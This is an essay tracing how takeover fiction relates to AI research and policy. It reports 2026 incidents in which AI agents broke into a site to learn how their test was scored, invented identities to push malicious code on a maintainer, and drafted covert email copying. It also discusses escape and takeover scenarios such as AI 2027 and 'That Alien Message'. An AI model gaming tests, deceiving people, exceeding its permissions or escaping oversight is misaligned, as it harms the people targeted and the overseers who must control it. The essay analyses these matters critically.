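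Many of these agents had impossible tasks and looked for some other way to get a passing score. METR judged that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. That judgement has limits, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. But they had more than a thousand records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning, which are good evidence about motive.

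The closest plot device is an instruction obeyed too literally, but the match is imperfect. The humanoids sincerely apply the Prime Directive, whereas METR found agents that recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The agents were pursuing a score that was supposed to measure whether they had followed their instructions.

Jones comes closer to the AI systems of 2026 when two machines that had been kept apart begin to work together over a line between Washington and Moscow. His machines then use missiles to protect the connection. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and no agent had to be defeated. More worryingly, OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, several days after the attack was over.

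Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. By the one used here it apparently wasn't, because as far as the public accounts show, OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a "significant loss of control" because agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing system. The article also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Russell has a good case under that definition, since a company that finds out days later what its agents did can't reliably direct or constrain them.

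California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. His complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. The company told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem.

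### False identities and a real maintainer

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the institute had set agents a hacking challenge and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

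In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

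The plot device that fits this case is the human agent. Like Wintermute, the program had reached a step that only a person could complete, although Wintermute pays and poisons its helpers and the program relied on lies. The Record points out that the program's main strategy was social, unlike those in the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed shortly before.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. The rest came from 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. It would be wrong to expect that rate elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agents thought the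 exercise was fictional.

People stopped the attempt in fairly ordinary ways. A maintainer read a proposed change and didn't like it, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

### Who checks the code?

Staying alert is harder when there is more to read. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code and doesn't account for their quality.

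The company has since reported, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of code contributions in September and that the daily volume per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the filing doesn't define a contribution, that nobody outside the company has verified such figures, and that the figures serve as advertising for a product Anthropic sells. Part of the rise from 80 to 90 per cent may therefore come from a change in what the company counted.

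Few other organisations have gone as far. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on a study that found AI had written about 29 per cent of a sample of American code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But according to Anthropic, coding agents now work on more than twice as large a proportion of the projects on GitHub as they did in late 2025.

This is an early, voluntary form of the gift that brings dependence. Claude does useful work, and people do less of it themselves. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Workers in Forster's Machine might truthfully have said the same, but they did not admit it.

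AI systems have also begun to take over checking. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and that a Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they go in. When the company tested this reviewer on past work, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. That improves on the people who missed them, but about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through. When the same kind of AI writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may also share the writer's blind spots, which was the problem with letting Colossus inspect itself.

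Anthropic's situation resembles that of the rent office somewhere between its first and third years. Its engineers still choose the goals and could go back to writing code by hand, though much more slowly. Claude reportedly "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so people lead most of the rest. In the filing, the company also says it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build one generation of models after another without meaningful human oversight or understanding. According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's measurements arrive so late that it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. Similarly, the people in Forster's story learn how much they depended on the Machine only when it stops.

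Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that American banks that use AI agents are limiting how long the agents can work, keeping passwords out of their reach, and planning how to carry on if they have to shut an agent down. These plans serve the same purpose as the respirators in Forster's story, which let people survive outside the Machine. Such plans take away much of a machine's leverage over the people who depend on it, provided that somebody practises them.

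### What the writers foresaw and what they missed

Williamson and Alfvén foresaw that people would hand over work to machines because the machines did it well, and Gibson foresaw that a program might need to get past a person as well as a lock. But they all gave their machines larger aims than passing a test. A plot in which 700 computers broke into a company to find out how their exam was marked would have seemed like a joke.

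The stories were also wrong about what would be difficult for machines. Colossus masters new mathematics easily but still doesn't understand human emotions after five years in power. AI models of 2026 learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they can talk about feelings, imitate a colleague and make up a believable person. Forbin evades Colossus by using the parts of life it doesn't understand, and people would have fewer chances to do that against a machine with these abilities.

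The writers also didn't expect the builders to be so unsure of what they had built. Sledge can recite the sentence that went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that this was a side effect of training meant to make its models resist hidden instructions, but according to Hindustan Times it wasn't certain.

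Of the elements the plots share, the lone expert who warns of the danger differs most from the situation in 2026. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Fleming had trouble getting anyone to listen to him, whereas Amodei has a large audience that has to decide how much to believe someone who is also building AI systems.

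## What AI researchers took from the stories

Most researchers who worry about AI takeover have probably read or watched some of these stories, but so have most of those who don't, and we can't tell from this where either group got its opinions. Three kinds of evidence are better. A researcher may cite a story, as Turchin does when he credits Hoyle with the scheme for a hostile message from space. A researcher may say in an interview or memoir that a story changed their mind or career. Or a historian may be able to trace an idea from fiction into research through letters, reading lists and conversations.

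Citations of stories, people's memories and similarities between ideas can all mislead as evidence of influence. People often reach a conclusion some other way, then cite a story because readers will recognise it. Memory is unreliable, and two people can have the same idea independently. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you what you research* (Dillon, 2022) says that claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be wrong or less clear than they seem. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as is widely believed. But his fiction about a space elevator did directly inspire Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that would haul things into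 space.

Carefully determining how stories influenced AI researchers is slow work. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) created an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, to find out how literature affected his life and work. There is less evidence about the researchers who first wrote about machines taking control, and it consists mostly of what they chose to cite.

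### Turing cites Butler

In a 1951 talk for BBC radio, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

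Turing clearly cites Butler's novel, but he makes a different argument. Butler's machines gain power because people tend them and can't do without them, whereas Turing's gain it by being cleverer than we are. Turing seems to have taken the outcome from the novel and supplied his own reasons for expecting it. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951, though Turing may have read Butler before then. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* points out that Turing and Butler both used the word "superseded", but the word is so ordinary that it adds very little to the evidence of the citation.

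Gonçalves thinks Turing also learned from Butler's manner, and reads the talk as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who feared losing their jobs. Turing assured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. On this reading, Turing did expect such machines, and hoped they would spread power more widely by turning the powerful into ordinary citizens. Butler's novel doesn't seem to have frightened him. In his other radio talk that year, he called the prospect of such machines a danger that could give us anxiety, but he put it some time in the next thousand years and dwelt on how humbled we would feel.

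### Wiener and the literal-minded genie

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took Butler more seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they believed a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that used the record of its past games to change the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

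Wiener worried mainly that machines would work faster than people could follow, so that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. An off switch would then be little help, because they wouldn't know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because he can't feel where his legs are. He also imagined a machine in charge of nuclear weapons that had learned from war games, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

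Norbert Wiener expected machines to cause trouble by following instructions literally, as magic does in stories. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. In Wiener's own example, a program to maximise a bottle factory's output bankrupts the owner by filling his warehouse with bottles he can't sell.

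Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the genies and talismans, because the checkers program, the war game and the bottle factory are enough to support it. The fables helped his readers quickly grasp a kind of failure that most of them had never seen in a machine. They also make that failure seem more common than it is, because people don't tell stories about wishes that are granted without harm.

### Good and Vinge take science fiction seriously

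I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its best-known form in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He added that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

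Technical papers rarely credit fiction so openly, but Good doesn't say that he got the idea of an intelligence explosion there. He had already described one in a 1959 report, which said that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. His remark that the point is rarely made outside fiction may refer only to the condition about control, which comes just before it. He does take at least one objection from fiction, citing a story he doesn't name in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it would lose its job. Good replies that the machine could improve itself bit by bit. He later influenced fiction in turn, as an adviser to Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew.

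Vernor Vinge was both a computer scientist and a novelist, so fiction could easily influence his thinking about AI. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "Singularity" for the point beyond which our present ways of predicting the world stop working. Nine of the essay's thirty numbered sources are fiction, among them Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, Frank Herbert's *Dune* and two of Vinge's own stories. He cites four works to show how awareness of the danger spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. Three are fiction, and the fourth is his January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

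Vinge suggests that science fiction writers were the first to feel the effects of the coming change. Those who tried to work out honestly what technology would do had once been able to set their wonders millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations soon reached something they couldn't describe, which he calls "an opaque wall across the future". If this is an accurate account of his own experience, he got the idea more from writing stories than from any particular story. His account is good evidence that fiction influenced his thinking, but it tells us little about the future, because a novelist's failure to imagine the 2030s may only reflect the limits of a novelist's imagination.

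Vinge argues that confining a superhuman machine would not keep it under control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One of their days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think, and he would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge also considers building in rules like Asimov's, but he expects that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

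### Twenty researchers talk about their reading

These men all chose to write about the far future of machines, so they are a poor sample of the profession. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied more ordinary researchers in *What AI researchers read*. They interviewed twenty people working on AI in Britain about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. McCarty's *AI & SF?* (2022) repeats their observation that such empirical studies had been lacking.

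They found six areas in which literature played a role, and Dillon gives examples of each:

| Area | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Research focus | *Neuromancer* made a team working on networks think about a "cooler interface"; Agatha Christie helped a researcher on emotion and computing to understand how people behave |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to be a real Susan Calvin |
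| Community | A major AI centre named two common rooms after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she should read them |
| Explaining research to the public | Researchers use *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* as examples, or begin by explaining why they are misleading |
| Ethical thinking | One pointed to Andrei Tarkovsky's films for questions about minds, another to Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* |
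| Imagining future societies | Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, Banks's Culture novels and the life of the Bloomsbury group |

Stories of machines that turn on people come up mainly as something researchers have to deal with when they talk to the public. Some interviewees said that such stories had influenced them too, but Dillon's summary gives no case of a researcher who came to fear a takeover because of one. The books they used to think about the future were mostly hopeful. In the Culture novels, for instance, superintelligent machines run a rich and tolerant society, and most people are content with this. *Neuromancer*, which is about an AI escaping its legal limits, influenced how an interface looked.

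Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the study a pilot and offer the six areas as categories for others to test. Interviews with twenty people in one country can show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. If one researcher in ten had started working on AI safety because of a film, there would be about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that a random sample of twenty included none of them, so the study could have missed them. The interviewees were also reporting on themselves, and many people would rather name a literary novelist such as Flaubert than a popular film such as *The Terminator* as an influence on their ethics. Dillon is also concerned that the books everyone is supposed to know seem to be mainly by white British and American men, which may put off people who haven't read them.

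### Yudkowsky's rule about fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligence since the 1990s and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the same trouble with *The Terminator* as Dillon's interviewees. When he brought up advanced AI, people responded more than half the time by citing that film, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He explains why he thinks they shouldn't in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had introduced the term in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. Fictional evidence is a scene from a story that somebody uses, knowingly or not, as if it were an observation about the world.

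He first distinguishes a story from a forecast. A forecaster can give an event a 30 per cent chance or say he doesn't know, but a novelist has to decide details such as who walked through the door and what she was carrying, and will choose what makes the better scene. The reader gets hundreds of these choices together under a short name, such as "the Terminator scenario", and forgets how many separate guesses it contains.

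Yudkowsky measures in bits how much evidence it takes to single out one possibility, with each bit ruling out half of those that remain. He treats the world of *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility among roughly 10³⁰. It takes 98 bits to narrow these down to four, and only two more to choose among the four. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering that possibility. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules gets everyone else arguing about that possibility without having given a reason to consider it.

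People say "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war were a historical event, though hardly anyone believes that the films are prophecies. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction this way. Somebody had argued that Vinge didn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, because a character with such a connection in *Marooned in Realtime* wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. It would have been reasonable to ask why Vinge wrote the character that way, since a novelist's choices are some evidence, though weak, of what the novelist expects.

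In this essay, Yudkowsky complains that films make his argument harder to get across, though people often say that fears like his come from films. Films suggest a long war against marching robots that humans might win, while he expected a superintelligence to win before anyone noticed a war. His rule that a film can't show that machines will attack us also means that sceptics can't dismiss the possibility just because it happens in films.

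Yudkowsky quotes a 2002 remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anybody had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and without being replaced. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but less fun to watch. He later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the subject respectable for many people. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who worked on language, argues that science fiction helped to motivate the book. He found it hard not to see HAL behind Bostrom's account of disaster, because HAL too is a single machine, good at everything, with a fixed goal that the people on board don't know about.

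This is only a resemblance, as Wilks half admits when he says that Bostrom's discussion of the disaster mentions no science fiction. Bostrom's remark about films suggests that he was wary of them twelve years earlier, though they could still have influenced him. Science fiction is more likely to have reached him through people he read. Wilks says that Yudkowsky seems to have had much influence on Bostrom, and Yudkowsky knew Vinge's work well. Wilks also complains that Bostrom says too little about how AI programs work, a criticism that could be fair whether or not science fiction influenced Bostrom.

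### "That Alien Message"

Seven months after his warning, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which the human race is the superintelligence. Its people are much cleverer than we are, and one in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change gives one bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many phone photos.

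The first 32 bits of the message resemble the next 32, and the pattern nearly repeats after 16,384. Scientists work out from these regularities that the message is a grid, like a picture, and after years of argument they suspect that it shows objects in a space of five dimensions. Ten years later a second grid arrives. The objects have moved slightly, so physicists can begin to work out the laws of motion. Thousands of years and many grids later, people can see creatures with tentacles moving an object about and making signs, trying to teach them the word for "rock".

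Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation on the aliens' computer, and that its makers are rather stupid. To get out, people pretend to be stupid themselves, persuade the aliens to connect them to the aliens' internet, and break into other computers. Then they pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The vials contain molecules that build tiny machines, which build better machines. The whole process takes three of the aliens' days, which is half a billion years for the people in the simulation.

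In Yudkowsky's story, the people who receive the message get control of its senders, which reverses what Hoyle and Elliot's aliens set out to do. Nothing in the story shows that Yudkowsky had *A for Andromeda* in mind, but his debt to Vinge is easier to trace. The fast-thinking prisoner who talks his way out appears in Vinge's 1993 essay, and both men took part in a debate about the Singularity on an email list in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Yudkowsky could still have thought of the prisoner himself, but he certainly had the opportunity to get the idea from Vinge.

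Yudkowsky says the moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence of his senses. He agrees with those who say there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data, since each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame.

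Whether the story breaks his own rule depends on what a reader takes from it. The point about limits is mathematical and holds without the story, and the flickering stars only illustrate it. The apple example, though, can easily mislead. Over a fall of one metre, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by something like a billionth of a metre, which no webcam could detect. A superintelligence might think of relativity, but it would have no reason to prefer it to Newton's theory from watching the apple.

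The escape is different, since it succeeds only because Yudkowsky decided it would. He chose that the aliens would never become suspicious, that their chemistry would allow tiny machines and that someone would mix the vials. He also chose the speeds. Half a billion years in three days means the people think about 60 billion times as fast as their makers, compared with a million times for Vinge's prisoner. The story can't show what would happen at a ratio of fifty, or to a machine that thought quickly but had to wait months for a laboratory result. It also puts the reader on the prisoners' side, so deceiving the jailers feels like common sense. This frames the question in advance, which Yudkowsky had objected to in films.

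Readers of a later fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky argued about the same problem. One complained that a character seemed wise only because the author had made his guesses come true, and compared this to a story in which a man prays and then wins the lottery. Such a story misleads even though people do pray and do win lotteries. Another reader replied that a story about someone who takes a woodworking class and then builds a decent table is fair, because that is what usually happens. By that standard, "That Alien Message" is fair if superhuman prisoners usually escape, but the story can't establish whether they do, and nobody has other evidence yet.

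### Forecasts in the form of stories

In 2025 two groups used stories much more directly to argue that AI might kill everyone. The first, a small organisation called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* online in April. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, and his co-authors included the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain's AI agents speed up its research, China steals one of them, and by the autumn of 2027 the company has a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4. Staff then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using it.

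*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee slows down, and a very small group of people keeps control. In the other, it votes to carry on because it fears China. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government, makes a deal with its Chinese rival, and eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. As in *Colossus*, two machines settle matters between themselves and bypass their governments. The resemblance may come from the book or the film, but anyone who starts with two hostile powers and an AI on each side would soon arrive at much the same plot.

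Critics said that "AI 2027" was science fiction presented as a forecast. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that it didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. A physicist who blogs as titotal made a more detailed criticism of the calculations behind the dates. One version of the forecast's model assumed that the length of task an AI can handle keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*, all the doublings together take *T* ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10*T*. With a first doubling of five months, the task length becomes infinite after 50 months, or just over four years.

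Its calculations separate *AI 2027* from a novel, but in one version of its model the starting point makes surprisingly little difference to the date. That version assumes that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. An AI that needs twenty doublings to reach some target gets there in about 44 months, and one that starts a thousand times further back and needs thirty arrives only four months later. The date therefore depends on the assumption almost as much as a date in a novel depends on the novelist's choice. There are reasons to expect some speeding up, since AI systems may help to build their successors, but they don't establish that the figure is 10 per cent.

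Kokotajlo and his co-authors accepted some of the criticisms of AI 2027 and revised its model. They had never claimed to know the date. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but that the key developments were about as likely to come after 2028 as before. They defended the story form by arguing that mistakes are hard to spot in vague predictions, whereas readers of a detailed scenario can point to the month they don't believe, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. They had also tested their ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises and asked more than a hundred people for comments. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, had anticipated American limits on chip exports to China and training runs costing a hundred million dollars.

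The defence is reasonable, within limits. Critics could find the faulty step because the authors had published their steps, which no novelist does. The 2021 success is also encouraging, though it is a single case and readers remember successful predictions more than failed ones. But adding detail makes a story more convincing and less likely to come true. If a scenario has twenty important events and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a chance of about 1 per cent. The authors knew this, but an alarmed reader may overlook it.

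Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They put their takeover story between chapters of argument. An AI called Sable works out a plan while its makers are testing it on mathematics problems overnight. It gets copies of itself onto other computers, acquires money and employs people who don't know what they are working for, much as Wintermute does. Later it releases a disease that causes cancers, and people come to rely on AI for the treatments, then die once Sable no longer needs them.

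Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the plot depends on a sudden leap in ability, and that the book doesn't do enough to show that such a leap is likely. If AI systems improved gradually, people would see weaker ones attempt the same things and fail, and would have time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that Sable's story is not a prediction. They compare themselves to someone watching an amateur play a strong chess program, who can't predict the moves but can predict who will win.

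The chess comparison answers the complaint about detail, since the chance that everyone dies could be high even if the chance of dying in exactly this way is tiny. But we know that chess programs beat amateurs because they have done it in countless games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, so confidence in the result has to come from the chapters of argument before and after the story. A reader who finds those chapters weak should not be persuaded by the Sable story, and Yudkowsky's own 2007 rule implies the same.

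## What the public and governments took from the stories

Few AI researchers have traced a fear of takeover to a film, but journalists have reported that films about dangerous computers influenced two American presidents, Ronald Reagan in 1983 and Joe Biden in 2023. In both cases, someone who watched the film with the president has described the occasion, which is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between the film's plot and a policy.

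### Reagan asks whether it could really happen

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military has put a computer in charge of launching its missiles. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games, reaches the computer by telephone and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up and tries to launch real missiles to win. It stops only after simulating every kind of nuclear war and finding that nobody wins.

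*WarGames* opened on Friday 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot, while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen.

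Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers. It warned that hostile foreign powers were already breaking into such systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do so too.

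Vessey could answer so quickly because others had been worrying about this for years. His staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed other countries could learn to do the same to the United States. Latham was an old friend of Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In 1967, just before the Pentagon began building ARPANET, Ware had warned in a paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and look around at will.

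Ware had also advised Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*. They asked him whether a boy could plausibly reach the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, over an ordinary telephone line. Ware said yes, because some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open. Reagan's question, prompted by the film, went to a man who had learned about the danger partly from Ware.

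The film led the president to ask whether outsiders could break into government computers, a risk the government already knew about. Officials couldn't easily ignore his question, so NSDD-145 probably came sooner than it otherwise would have, although the government might have acted before long anyway. In the summer of the film's release, the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee, known as the 414s, who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

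The screening came about partly through Lasker's family connections. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that the Reagans used to come to his parents' Saturday dinners in Hollywood. Shortly before the film opened, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the screening through her office.

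Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room at Camp David, remembers that everyone was quiet when the film ended and that Mrs Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. He accepts that the film stayed on the president's mind but denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying that Reagan had formed his opinions on those long before. This is compatible with Kaplan's account, which concerns computer security, a subject on which Reagan may not have had an opinion already.

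The government also responded to only part of the story. The directive, as Kaplan describes it, dealt with people who break into computers, which is how Lightman starts the trouble. But the disaster in the film nearly happens because the military has replaced its officers with a machine that can't distinguish a game from a war. At least one general, NORAD commander James Hartinger, had noticed that danger. He had a drink with the writers after they toured his base. According to Lasker, he loved the film's message about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, because the Defense Department kept urging him to remove people to save time.

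Congress then fought over the directive because it put the NSA, which the law barred from spying on Americans, in charge of securing the whole country's computers, including private ones. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, got a law passed to override it. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who has worked on technology policy, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees had also watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and that some people in these debates described it as realistic.

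Later retellings give the film more credit than this. MEL Magazine's introduction thanks the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for the lack of accidental nuclear wars. David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly based Lightman, says that because Reagan saw the film, both superpowers disconnected more of their systems and put more people in the loop. Lewis gives no evidence that the Soviets did this, and Kaplan's account doesn't support his claim about the United States.

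David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, describes a "WarGames effect", in which scientists advise filmmakers partly to frighten the public into supporting a cause. Asteroid researchers, for example, hoped that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) would stop people laughing at the idea that an object from space might hit the Earth. Whether or not Ware had any such plan, his warning spread further through *WarGames* than it had through his paper.

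### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is an AI called the Entity, which has got into the networks of intelligence agencies and armed forces around the world. It can falsify what people see on their screens, and in the opening minutes it tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. It also employs human agents, as Wintermute does in *Neuromancer*. Several governments want to capture it rather than destroy it, because whoever controlled it would have power over the others.

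President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. If Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Boak and O'Brien (2023) quote him in *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report published on 30 October, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

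Reed implied that Biden was already concerned about AI, and the rest of the report supports this. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet had each devoted two meetings to AI. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard that three seconds of someone's voice were enough to fake a whole conversation. In June he met critics of the technology companies in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. The film didn't reach American cinemas until July, when leading AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

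Within three days, the press had exaggerated the anecdote. On 1 November, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, then quoted the same sentence from Reed, which doesn't support that claim. A day later, *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on a military news site, said that the film had partly inspired his latest push on AI. Neither article had a new source, and both claims left out the "if" in Reed's sentence.

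Reed was in a good position to know. He continued to oversee the work, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) names him as the official convening its AI council. But his account is one man's charming story about his boss, told on the day of a big announcement, and nobody has published a memo or minutes in which Biden asks about the Entity, as Reagan asked about *WarGames*.

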